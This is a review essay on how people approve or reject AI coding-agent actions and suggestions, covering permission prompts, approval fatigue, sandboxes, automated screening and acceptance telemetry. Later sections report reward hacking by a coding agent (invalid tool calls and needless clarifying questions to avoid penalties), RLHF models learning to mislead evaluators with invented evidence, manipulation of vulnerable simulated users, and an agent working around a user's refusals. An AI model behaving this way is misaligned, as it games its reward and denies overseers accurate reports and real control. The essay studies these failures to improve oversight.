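A command can be hard to judge even when it is harmless. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asked OpenAI's agent Codex to replace one word in a file. The approval prompt showed a script that checked whether the file existed, replaced the word and searched for the result. It also offered to stop asking about the editing command, which can change other files too. A short command can reveal even less. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever setup.py contains.

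Sometimes an action is dangerous because of the steps that came before it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name looks ordinary, so someone who sees only the last request has no reason to refuse it.

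### How often people refuse

Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, asks users to approve both plans and individual actions. Users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Anthropic argues that the high approval rate for permission prompts suggests many users click without reading.

The 97% acceptance rate can't establish this by itself, because it doesn't show whether the refused commands were the dangerous ones. It also omits actions that no longer trigger a prompt. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point bypassed prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions start with prompts bypassed.

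The gap between plans and commands is hard to interpret too. Plans appear less often, so people have less chance to tire of them. But plans are also easier to read than shell commands, and they involve preferences, such as which library to use. Rejecting a plan loses little work because the agent hasn't started the task, and a user may reject a sound plan just to add a requirement. Plans may also be flawed more often. So showing fewer command prompts might not make people treat commands as they treat plans.

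### The test with a seeded dangerous command

Anthropic also ran an experiment in which it knew which command was dangerous. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a specially prepared environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, but approving it did not run anything harmful.

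Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the command. An automated check, in which a separate model reviews each action, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The published counts are enough to calculate how the testers' rejections and the automated blocks overlapped.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

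Requiring both the check and the tester to approve each command would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. The testers would have added little because they caught only 5% of the commands the check missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. The commands the check missed were apparently harder for people to catch too.

Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. This fits approval fatigue, in which people stop reading prompts because they see so many. But testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session, so long sessions can't explain most of the failures, although testers may have brought the habit of approving from their ordinary work. The early and late figures also come from different people, because each tester saw only one seeded command. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been less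 careful from the start.

The testers had less to lose than a programmer working on their own project. Someone who approves a deletion in a disposable test environment might refuse it at work, where they know which files matter. But people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful, and real mistakes are often harder to spot than a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, since it used the findings to justify making its automated check the default.

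The published results do not include how often testers rejected harmless commands. If they rejected 3% of them, the overall rejection rate in ordinary use, their d′ would be about 0.8 and their c about 1.5, which would mean they had some ability to recognise danger but were very reluctant to reject anything.

Evidence from real projects also suggests that scrutiny falls with experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of pull requests (proposed sets of code changes) written by AI agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Approval of pull requests written by people fell in the same projects over the same period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. But the approval rate doesn't show whether they became careless or learned which changes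 agents handle well.

### Reports of damaged files

To study what happens when controls fail, Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, dated from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing their access to files. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, and the others demonstrated or described a weakness.

User review was a factor in 105 reports. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave them too little information to make an informed decision (six reports belong to both groups). In most of these cases, a clearer prompt would have helped only if it had also led people to keep prompts switched on. Zhong and colleagues argue that people switch prompts off because the prompts are frequent and uninformative.

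The reports can't show how much riskier automatic approval is without data on how often people use it. The 80 cases make up 28% of the total, close to the 25% of Claude Code sessions that start with prompts bypassed, but the two figures cover different products and periods, so their similarity doesn't show that the risk is the same. People are also more likely to post about a wiped drive than about a small mistake they quickly fixed.

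Besides prompts, the model's errors also contributed to 168 reports, and weaknesses in the software that controls the agent contributed to 218.

### What practitioners say they do

Two studies from autumn 2026 asked practitioners how they handle approval requests. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

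People may overestimate how carefully they review prompts. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a smaller study of 16 people who use agents, only three said they read prompts carefully, and thirteen said they chose "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away. Salerno and colleagues warn that a permission system that learns from past approvals could wrongly treat those choices as considered preferences.

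Practitioners scrutinize some requests more than others. In the larger survey, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. Almost everyone was more willing to allow read-only access, but 61.7% would never give an agent access to sensitive data. These two attitudes can conflict, because an agent needs only read-only access to see the contents of a password file.

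Many developers who carefully review a coding agent's code still approve some of its actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the rest, 67% did, and the difference was not significant.

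Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. Awareness may not cause the carelessness, since both could come from working in a particular kind of job. Still, the result suggests that another general warning about agents would achieve little.

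Developers who inspected diffs, which show the old and new lines, were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action, including access to secrets and destructive commands, without close review. A diff gives people something specific to check, but careful people may also be more likely to open one.

These answers are limited to what people remember and are willing to admit. Approving an action without close review can also be sensible, for example when an agent runs the same test for the tenth time. The surveys don't measure how many approved actions were harmful.

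### Asking less often

The simplest response to approval fatigue is to ask about fewer actions. A tool might allow all reading within the project and ask only before deleting files or sending data elsewhere. Suppose that people catch 5% of dangerous actions when prompts are constant and 17% when they are rare, as in the test with seeded commands. If the agent carries out everything else without asking, fewer prompts help when

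s × 17% > 5%

where s is the share of dangerous actions that still trigger a prompt. The break-even point is about 29%, so a fairly crude rule for choosing which actions need a prompt could be an improvement. But even if the rule found every dangerous action, people would still approve 83% of them. Asking less often saves a lot of time, but it can't make approval a strong safeguard by itself.

"Always allow" buttons are a risky way to reduce prompts. A user who clicks one to run a single Python script may give the agent permission to run any Python program. *Options, Not Clicks* proposes a narrower version that limits each permission to particular resources, such as one folder. Its participants used this version more than the ordinary one, but each permission covered less. The right boundary is hard to choose because a narrow one leads to more prompts.

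A sandbox restricts the files and other resources that an agent's commands can reach, so the agent can work inside it without asking for approval. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82.2% of respondents were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. But Zhong and colleagues found 41 reports in which the sandbox didn't suit the work. It could block ordinary tasks such as building a program, which encouraged people to turn it off. Agents could also still delete project files inside it.

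### Showing the effects of an action

Prompts could also tell people more about what an action will do. Hossain and colleagues tested this with 80 volunteers, who each judged 12 requests from an agent working with email, documents or purchases. Half the requests would have broken the user's instructions. Each group of 20 saw a different prompt, and the first three prompts showed progressively more information. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but also stated the combined effect of the earlier steps and the requested action, such as sending the auditor a file built from raw invoice rows. The d′ and c values below come from the published totals.

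| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests refused | Median time | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 s | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| Exact details, such as file and recipient | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 s | 1.45 | 0.56 |
| Details, original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 s | 1.60 | 0.35 |
| The same facts, organised around the combined effect | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 s | 1.77 | 0.19 |

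People who saw more evidence were better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones and also more willing to refuse. They refused 76% of unsafe requests and 14% of safe ones. If they had only become more willing to refuse, with sensitivity (d′) still at 1.26 and the response criterion (c) at 0.19, they would have refused about 67% of unsafe requests and about 21% of safe ones.

Most of the improvement came from adding information, and the benefit of organising it around the effect is uncertain. After adjustment, the last prompt reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When violations depended on a chain of steps, the two groups each approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests.

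Detailed prompts also take time. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of them unsafe, and people respond as they did in the experiment. With the most detailed prompt instead of the short description, they would refuse about three more unsafe requests and about 58 more safe ones, and spend an extra 4.7 hours reading. In practice, they would probably catch fewer unsafe requests than this, because such requests are much rarer at work than in the experiment. It therefore makes more sense to show this much evidence only for actions that could do serious harm.

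A statement of effects can also be wrong. In a separate test, the software behind these statements detected 107 of 120 violations. The volunteers saw only correct statements, so the experiment doesn't show what people do when a confidently worded statement omits the harmful part. Hossain and colleagues want each claim to link to the recorded events behind it, and missing evidence to be marked as missing.

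A tool can let the agent act and hold back the results instead of predicting the effects. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that stores an agent's changes separately until the user accepts or discards them. The user sees which files actually changed, and the agent can inspect and undo its own mistakes. In eight of 11 test tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents corrected the damage themselves. In the other three, the user could still discard the changes. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less.

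Reversible changes would help with many of the accidents in the reports. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the cases involved data or secrets that the user could not fully recover. But a file system cannot recall an email or make a leaked password secret again, so the design by Zhong and colleagues still requires the user's permission before the agent reads sensitive files. The user also has to review the changes at the end, and accepting them all unread would make any damage permanent.

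### Approving the plan

Approving a plan replaces many small decisions with one larger one, made before the agent has done any work, when it is easy to change direction. It also suits the problems that developers most often step in to correct, because a plan can reveal a misunderstanding that no single command would. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% had intervened because the agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, and 51% because it changed more than they had asked. Only 34% had intervened because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

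Approving a plan gives weaker protection against harmful details than approving each action. "Clean up old test data" may be a reasonable step, but the command that carries it out could delete the wrong folder. The agent may also meet an unexpected error and do something the plan never mentioned. And people can miss flaws in the plan itself, as they did in the experiment that asked questions about plans.

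Approval of a plan should therefore cover only the actions in the plan, and the tool should ask again if the agent needs to do something else. Developers seem to want this. Among those who had intervened because an agent exceeded the request, 59% wanted it to check in when it departed from the original plan, compared with 34% of other developers. Salerno and colleagues also cite an experiment in which 48 people preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming only at the end. Deciding what counts as a departure is difficult, since an agent that asks about every small change will again produce a stream of prompts.

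### Setting limits in advance

Rules that people set before an agent starts work should be less vulnerable to fatigue, because people make them once and without time pressure. But they work only if people are willing to commit themselves in advance. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as managing email and arranging a trip. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

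One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, an automated review allowed some actions and passed the rest to the person. People in the third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Approve every action | Automated review first | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
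| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Unrequested actions approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the agent was working. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, people approved 133 when prompted, and "allow" rules let through the other 15. Setting the rules also took time, so this group did not reliably save time overall, even though they saw fewer prompts.

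The high approval rate in this group partly reflects who saw the prompts. For example, people who chose "never" for private data did not see prompts about it, and they may have been the most likely to refuse. But this can't explain the weaker protection overall, because the 39.6% includes everything that "never" rules blocked. After correction for multiple comparisons, the difference from approving every action remained significant, but the difference from automated review did not.

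The 16 "never" rules blocked 31 unrequested actions, but also 11 that the task required. None of the tasks required access to private data, so choosing "never" for it would have prevented every privacy violation without blocking any necessary action. Yet 23 of the 35 people chose "ask", and they approved 32 of the 46 requests. They could not have known in advance that the tasks wouldn't need private data. Yan suggests showing people examples of what a rule would cover before they choose, and offering narrower rules, such as allowing messages to one recipient.

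A rule also needs software to enforce it, because telling an agent in ordinary language not to touch a folder doesn't prevent it from doing so. Zhong and colleagues found 38 reports in which the model ignored such an instruction and 28 in which the instruction had dropped out of the agent's working text during a long session.

Even an enforced refusal can be ambiguous. After one of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and continued in another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. A user may be refusing only a particular command, which leaves the agent free to find another route, or refusing its result, such as the deletion of files, which should rule out every route. A prompt with a single "Deny" button doesn't let the user say which they mean.

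### Automated screening

Automated screening software reviews each action, lets routine ones proceed, and blocks or escalates the rest. In the test with seeded commands, its catch rate stayed the same however long the session lasted. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated screening. This evidence is weaker than the test's, because users chose their own mode and a model judged the harm.

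The 89% catch rate applies to commands that were clearly dangerous. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. Employees had caught and refused some of the 52 themselves. The same version blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, which helps explain why users find screening less disruptive than constant prompts.

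The response to a problem matters as much as how often the check finds one. In Yan's experiment, the automated review passed all seven unrequested actions on to the participants, who approved 46% of them. If the software had blocked those actions, none would have gone ahead. Hossain and colleagues tested blocking without a person involved. In 120 runs designed to lead an agent into a violation, blocking reduced the number of runs with a forbidden action from 52 to 6. The number of harmless tasks completed fell from 104 to 100 out of 120.

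Users may not know what the software has decided for them. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The commercial agents often made users choose between frequent prompts and automated review they could barely see or control. In one case, the Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, although the user had selected "Needs approval". Users who believe an agent will ask first have little reason to watch it, so a tool should show which actions the software approved and let users change the approval rules.

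Screening also changes what people do. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports, from an earlier Anthropic study, that experienced Claude Code users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often. Interrupting works only while someone is watching, and it comes too late for an action that takes a second and can't be undone. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Whether or not a person should be the main safeguard, the prompt for such a change should look different from the hundreds that people have learned to dismiss. It should show which system will change, the expected effect and whether anyone can reverse it.

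## Reading acceptance logs after release

Once a product is in use, its maker can record every suggestion it shows and what each person does next. These usage logs, also called telemetry, cover far more people and more ordinary work than an experiment can. But they don't show which suggestions were flawed, so they can't be used to calculate a catch rate.

### What a log contains

| Event | What the log establishes | What it leaves open |
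|---|---|---|
| Shown | The suggestion appeared on the screen | Whether the person looked at it |
| Accepted | The person pressed Tab | Whether they read it first |
| Rejected | The person typed on, pressed Escape or moved the cursor | Whether they noticed a flaw, disliked the style or never looked |
| Edited | The accepted text changed | Whether the edit removed a flaw, added one or only renamed something |
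| Retained | The text is still there after a set time | Whether it is correct or nobody has found the flaw yet |

*Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022) describes how GitHub Copilot measured retention. It checked each accepted suggestion after 30 seconds and again after two, five and ten minutes. A suggestion counted as "mostly unchanged" if the programmer had altered less than a third of it. A long line would therefore count as mostly unchanged even if the programmer had fixed a bug in it by changing "<" to "<=".

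Some companies record more. JetBrains separates explicit cancellations, such as pressing Escape, from cases where the programmer keeps typing, because a cancellation is more likely to mean that the suggestion was annoying. The assistant studied in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also logs the preceding code, how long each suggestion took to produce and how much of it the developer accepted. Even these logs don't record what the programmer does between two events, a gap that Mozannar and colleagues point out. A programmer who waits ten seconds before pressing Tab could be reading carefully or glancing at a phone.

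Rejections are as ambiguous as acceptances. *From Guessing to Placeholding* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 3 million logged interactions at the Chinese technology company Tencent. In about 61% of cases, the programmer either edited a suggestion after accepting it, or rejected it and then wrote code that was more than 80% similar to it. Zhu and colleagues conclude that models often get most of a suggestion right but guess wrong at particular points.

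The 61% combines two behaviours, each of which can have more than one meaning. A programmer who rejects a long condition containing "age < 18" and types the same condition with "age <= 18" has caught a flaw. Another may reject a good line because typing it is quicker than reading it. Both count as rejections of code nearly identical to what the programmer then typed.

### The link to productivity

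Acceptance rate became a common measure of success partly because of the Copilot study. In February and March 2022, GitHub surveyed people using a free preview of Copilot and matched 2,047 responses to four weeks of usage data. Respondents rated 12 statements about their productivity on a five-point scale, and Ziegler and colleagues averaged the ratings.

Acceptance rate correlated with this score more strongly than any other usage measure, but the correlation was still weak at 0.24, which accounts for only about 6% of the variation between people (0.24²). Retention measures had weaker correlations, particularly over longer periods. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that acceptance rate was good enough for coarse monitoring, but that finer questions needed other methods.

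The survey measured how productive people felt. Someone who overlooks flaws will accept more suggestions and may also feel faster, at least until the bugs appear. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion*, the JetBrains paper, cites a 2025 experiment in which experienced developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, when they had taken about 20% longer. AI tools have improved a lot since then, so the slowdown may no longer exist, but a company can't rule it out by asking users how productive they feel.

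Acceptance also depends heavily on who is using the tool and in which editor. Jiang and colleagues analysed 66,329 interactions at a large technology company and built a model that predicted whether a developer would accept a suggestion before it appeared. The model was right 92% of the time on a test set with equal numbers of acceptances and rejections. Two of its most important inputs were the developer's past acceptance ratio and the version of the code editor. Accepted suggestions tended to come from older editor versions, even though newer versions generally came with newer AI models. Perhaps the people who updated their editors were also harder to please. Whatever the reason, a fall in acceptance after an update doesn't establish that the suggestions got worse.

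### Why rates from different products don't compare

The table lists some published acceptance rates. The figure for Meta's assistant comes from *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026). The figures for Google's Smart Paste, which proposes corrections to code a developer has just pasted, come from *Smart Paste* (Nguyen, Herzog and colleagues, 2025). *Experience with GitHub Copilot for Developer Productivity at Zoominfo* (Bakal, Dasdan and colleagues, 2025) reports on a business data company where more than 400 developers use Copilot.

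| Product and users | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|
| Copilot, users of the 2022 preview | 27% |
| Copilot, 535 Python programmers at Microsoft | 21% |
| Copilot, Zoominfo, late 2024 | 33% |
| CodeCompose, Meta | 22% |
| JetBrains code completion | about 30% |
| Smart Paste, Google's main editor | 45% |
| Smart Paste, Google's editor for database scripts | 49% |
| Smart Paste, Google's notebook editor | 35% |

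The three Smart Paste rates come from the same model. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the rate is lower in the notebook because its code sits in separate cells, which makes edits harder to display. Display also affected acceptance in the main editor, where suggestions used to vanish as soon as the developer moved the cursor or scrolled. When Google kept each one visible for at least two seconds, the acceptance rate rose by 30.4%.

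Acceptance of Smart Paste also rose over time without any change to the model. Developers had begun to accept imperfect suggestions because correcting them was quicker than fixing the pasted code by hand. Nguyen and colleagues interpret this as growing trust, but acceptance would also rise if developers were becoming careless.

Acceptance rates also depend on what is counted. At Zoominfo, developers accepted 33% of suggestions but only 20% of suggested lines. In the 33% figure, a partly accepted suggestion counts as accepted, and a one-line suggestion counts as much as a ten-line one. The two percentages imply that the average acceptance added about 40% fewer lines than the average suggestion contained (20 ÷ 33 is about 0.6), either because developers preferred short suggestions or because they took only part of the long ones. The overall rate also depends on the mix of languages. Zoominfo's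 developers accepted about 30% of suggestions in their four main programming languages, but fewer in formats such as HTML and SQL.

Retention figures have the same problem. In Google's main editor, 58% of the characters added by Smart Paste were still there after 30 minutes, compared with 54% for ordinary code completion. Copilot's strictest measure in 2022 counted only whole suggestions left unchanged. If a developer corrects one character in a 100-character suggestion, Google's measure gives 99% retention and Copilot's gives 0%.

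A company can also raise its acceptance rate by showing fewer suggestions. Suppose programmers see 1,000 suggestions and accept 300. If a filter hides 300 of the 700 they would have rejected, the rate rises from 30% to 43%, but they still accept the same code with the same flaws. In randomised tests on three programming languages, JetBrains' filter raised the acceptance rate by 33% to 48%, while the share of code written by the tool fell by 10% to 14%. None of those falls was statistically significant, but each test had fewer than 300 users and could easily have missed a real loss.

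### When acceptance becomes the target

A measure tends to become less informative once people optimise for it, which is known as Goodhart's law. Mozannar and colleagues tested what would happen if a tool chose among suggestions by predicting which one the programmer was most likely to accept.

They trained a model on Copilot logs to predict acceptance from the suggestion and the code before it. They took 164 Python problems with known solutions and cut each solution off at every possible point, from its first token to the complete answer, so every version was correct up to where it stopped. The model rated each version, and an ideal ranking would have put the complete solution first.

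When the prompt contained only a description of the problem, the model's top-ranked fragment could be of any length. Once the prompt also contained one or more lines of the solution, the model tended to rank short fragments highest. In over 60 of the 164 problems, the top-ranked fragment was in the shortest fifth of the possible lengths, and in at least 40 it was a single token.

Short suggestions have an advantage because they contain less for the programmer to object to. If each line has a 90% chance of being what the programmer wants, independently of the others, a one-line suggestion is right 90% of the time and a seven-line suggestion only 48%. But suggesting only the first line of a seven-line function saves the programmer little work. The model had learned only from Copilot's suggestions, so if those were often short, they may have added to the bias. The experiment also ranked existing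 code, and nobody tested the rankings on programmers.

GitHub later described a similar problem in *The road to better completions*. The company had optimised the original Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, which could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. It now also measures how many accepted characters remain in the code. With its new model, that number rose by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%.

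Counting retained characters creates the opposite incentive, toward longer suggestions. An early version of the new model produced overly long suggestions with too many comments, so GitHub had to penalize unnecessary comments. GitHub doesn't attribute the problem to the retained-characters measure, but comments would score well on it because they add characters and programmers have little reason to delete text that can't break the program.

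GitHub now runs several checks before releasing a new model. It accepts the model's suggestions automatically in test projects and measures how often the programs still build and pass their tests. Another language model scores the suggestions, GitHub's own developers try them, and a randomised experiment compares the new model with the old one. The test projects give the most direct evidence of flaws, but only of flaws that the tests cover.

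### Training on accept and reject signals

A company can go further and train its model directly on what users accept. Cursor, which makes a code editor, does this for Tab, its inline suggestion model. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the method, a form of reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely if they earn a high reward. In a simplified example, the model earns 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If a is the chance that the user accepts, then

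expected reward = 0.75 × a − 0.25 × (1 − a) = a − 0.25

Showing a suggestion therefore raises the model's expected reward only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. This resembles the time-saving rule for inline suggestions, except that the model learns when to show nothing instead of relying on a separate filter. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the suggestion's length. The company takes about two hours to release an updated model and collect the data for the next round of training.

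The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The main benefit was fewer interruptions. Cursor did not report how many of the accepted suggestions were flawed.

Accepted code earns the same reward whether or not it has a flaw. Suppose the model can write a database query in two ways. Programmers accept the safe version 40% of the time, and a shorter version with a security flaw 50% of the time because it looks simpler. The expected rewards are 0.15 and 0.25, so training favours the flawed version. A penalty for code that someone later has to repair would help, but a security flaw may take months to surface, and by then the model will have had hundreds of updates.

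Cursor uses a similar method for Composer, its coding agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes two ways the agent learned to earn reward without doing better work. One involved tool calls, which an agent must format correctly to read a file or run a command. Cursor used to discard examples with invalid tool calls from its training data, so Composer learned to produce invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the penalty for failing. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

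The other problem was that Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward came from its edits, so it could lower its score by making a bad edit but not by asking a question. Some questions are useful, so a user reading any one of them would have had little reason to suspect a problem. Cursor noticed because it was tracking how often the agent edited code, and it changed the reward after seeing that rate fall.

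Cursor argues that cheating is harder when the feedback comes from real users, because people trying to finish their work reject failures that a benchmark might miss. That is plausible for failures users notice, such as an agent that never edits anything, but if a wrong edit looks right, the user keeps the code and doesn't complain. In a randomised test of Composer 1.5, edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. Both measures would also improve if the agent's mistakes became harder to spot.

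Averages can also hide harm to a small group. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of these users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate those few while behaving appropriately with everyone else. If something similar happened in a product, the overall acceptance rate would hardly change. Companies that train on feedback should therefore examine samples from different groups of users, such as beginners.

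### Does training on approval make errors harder to catch?

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with people. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Asking people to rate every output would be too expensive, so developers usually train with an automatic stand-in for human approval.

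One task was to answer a question about a long passage and argue for the answer. The stand-in was a model trained on either human judgements of similar arguments or general preferences between chatbot answers. The other task was to write a program, with a reward for passing the two easiest tests. This imitated how people in a pilot study had checked programs using a few simple tests of their own.

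The researchers then hired 35 people, who had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students, who had ten minutes to judge each program. The table shows how often they approved wrong outputs.

| Task and source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
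| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely improved at the tasks. Their wrong answers came with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. Their wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so lack of effort doesn't explain the change. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the model's errors misled people far less often.

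A later test casts doubt on the size of the effect. In *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind the experiment. During training, the software had cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The model that supplied the reward did not receive the passage, so it could reward a persuasive argument but could not determine whether the answer was right. The software had also truncated about a third of the programming problems.

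Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with general chatbot preferences, the full passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original set-up. When they restored the shortened passages and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the tests with people or retrain the models for the other two rows of the table. Their results suggest that ordinary RLHF misleads people less than the original figures imply, but don't rule out the effect.

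The faulty set-up may be more relevant to acceptance logs than the repaired one. A reward model that never sees the passage has no information about correctness, and a Tab press provides little more if the programmer didn't check the code. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback, which they distinguish from the paid annotators' ratings used in ordinary RLHF.

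### Monitoring for flaws

A company can learn about flaws from an acceptance log only if it adds information about which suggestions were wrong.

1. Give every suggestion an identifier when it appears. Store it with the surrounding code and the versions of the model and interface.
2. Follow the accepted lines through the project's history. When someone changes them, check for a link to a bug report, a failed test or a security alert.
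3. Draw random samples of accepted suggestions that someone later fixed, accepted suggestions that nobody fixed, and rejected suggestions.
4. Ask experts to judge each sampled suggestion without telling them what the user did or which interface the user had.
5. Scale the results up to the size of each group, and compare interface versions that users received at random.

The identifier matters because it is hard to work out later where a line came from. Google's logs for Smart Paste recorded every change to a file, but not whether the developer had typed it, pasted it or accepted it from an AI tool. The team had to guess from the size and position of each change. In a manual check of about 200 examples of a paste and its corrections, just over 80% looked plausible. The team's rule also stopped following a paste once the developer edited another part of the file, so it missed most corrections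 made elsewhere. Outside researchers have even less information. Some have compared how often code changed before and after Copilot's release, which can't show whether the changed lines came from an AI system.

Later fixes reveal only some of the flaws. Suppose a log contains 100,000 accepted suggestions and 200,000 rejected ones, and experts review 1,000 of them. (Suggestions that people edited before adding them to the project would need a group of their own, so the example leaves them out.)

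| Group | Suggestions | Reviewed | Flawed in sample | Estimated flawed in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted, later fixed | 2,000 | 200 | 120 | 1,200 |
| Accepted, no later fix | 98,000 | 400 | 12 | 2,940 |
| Rejected | 200,000 | 400 | 20 | 10,000 |

About 4,140 accepted suggestions were flawed, and the fixes revealed only 29% of them. The other 80 fixes in the first sample had different causes, such as a change in what the program was supposed to do. The estimate for the unfixed group is rough because it is based on only 12 flaws in 400 suggestions, and the true total for that group could plausibly be anywhere from 1,500 to 5,100.

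The review also yields a catch rate of 10,000 ÷ 14,140, or 71%. Users rejected 67% of all suggestions, so they would have caught about 67% of the flaws by rejecting suggestions at random. They were either barely able to tell sound suggestions from flawed ones or weren't trying to.

Reviewers need enough time and the means to run the code. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check a few outputs can be misled in the same way as users. Experts who spend one minute on each suggestion would probably miss the flaws that users missed, so the estimate would be too low. Having two people independently review some of the same suggestions gives an idea of how much a single reviewer overlooks.

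A company comparing two interfaces should assign each person to one of them and count flaws per finished task or per thousand lines of code. Counting flaws per suggestion can mislead because people adapt. JetBrains tested software that blocked about 20% of requests for suggestions, but the number of suggestions generated per user fell by only 13.8% because users' changed behaviour created new occasions for suggestions. The company should also track both versions for the same length of time, since people have had less time to find bugs in last week's code than in last month's.

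Logs alone can make a new design look better than it is. Zhu and colleagues tested an assistant that leaves a blank where it is unsure, such as the size of a discount, and lets the programmer jump to the blank with the Tab key. Across 1.8 million interactions, programmers using this version spent 31% less time reading and editing each suggestion and made 37% fewer cursor moves and edits. They may have had fewer wrong guesses to correct, but they may also have checked the rest of the line less carefully once the assistant pointed out the uncertain part. Experts could distinguish between these explanations by reviewing samples from both versions.

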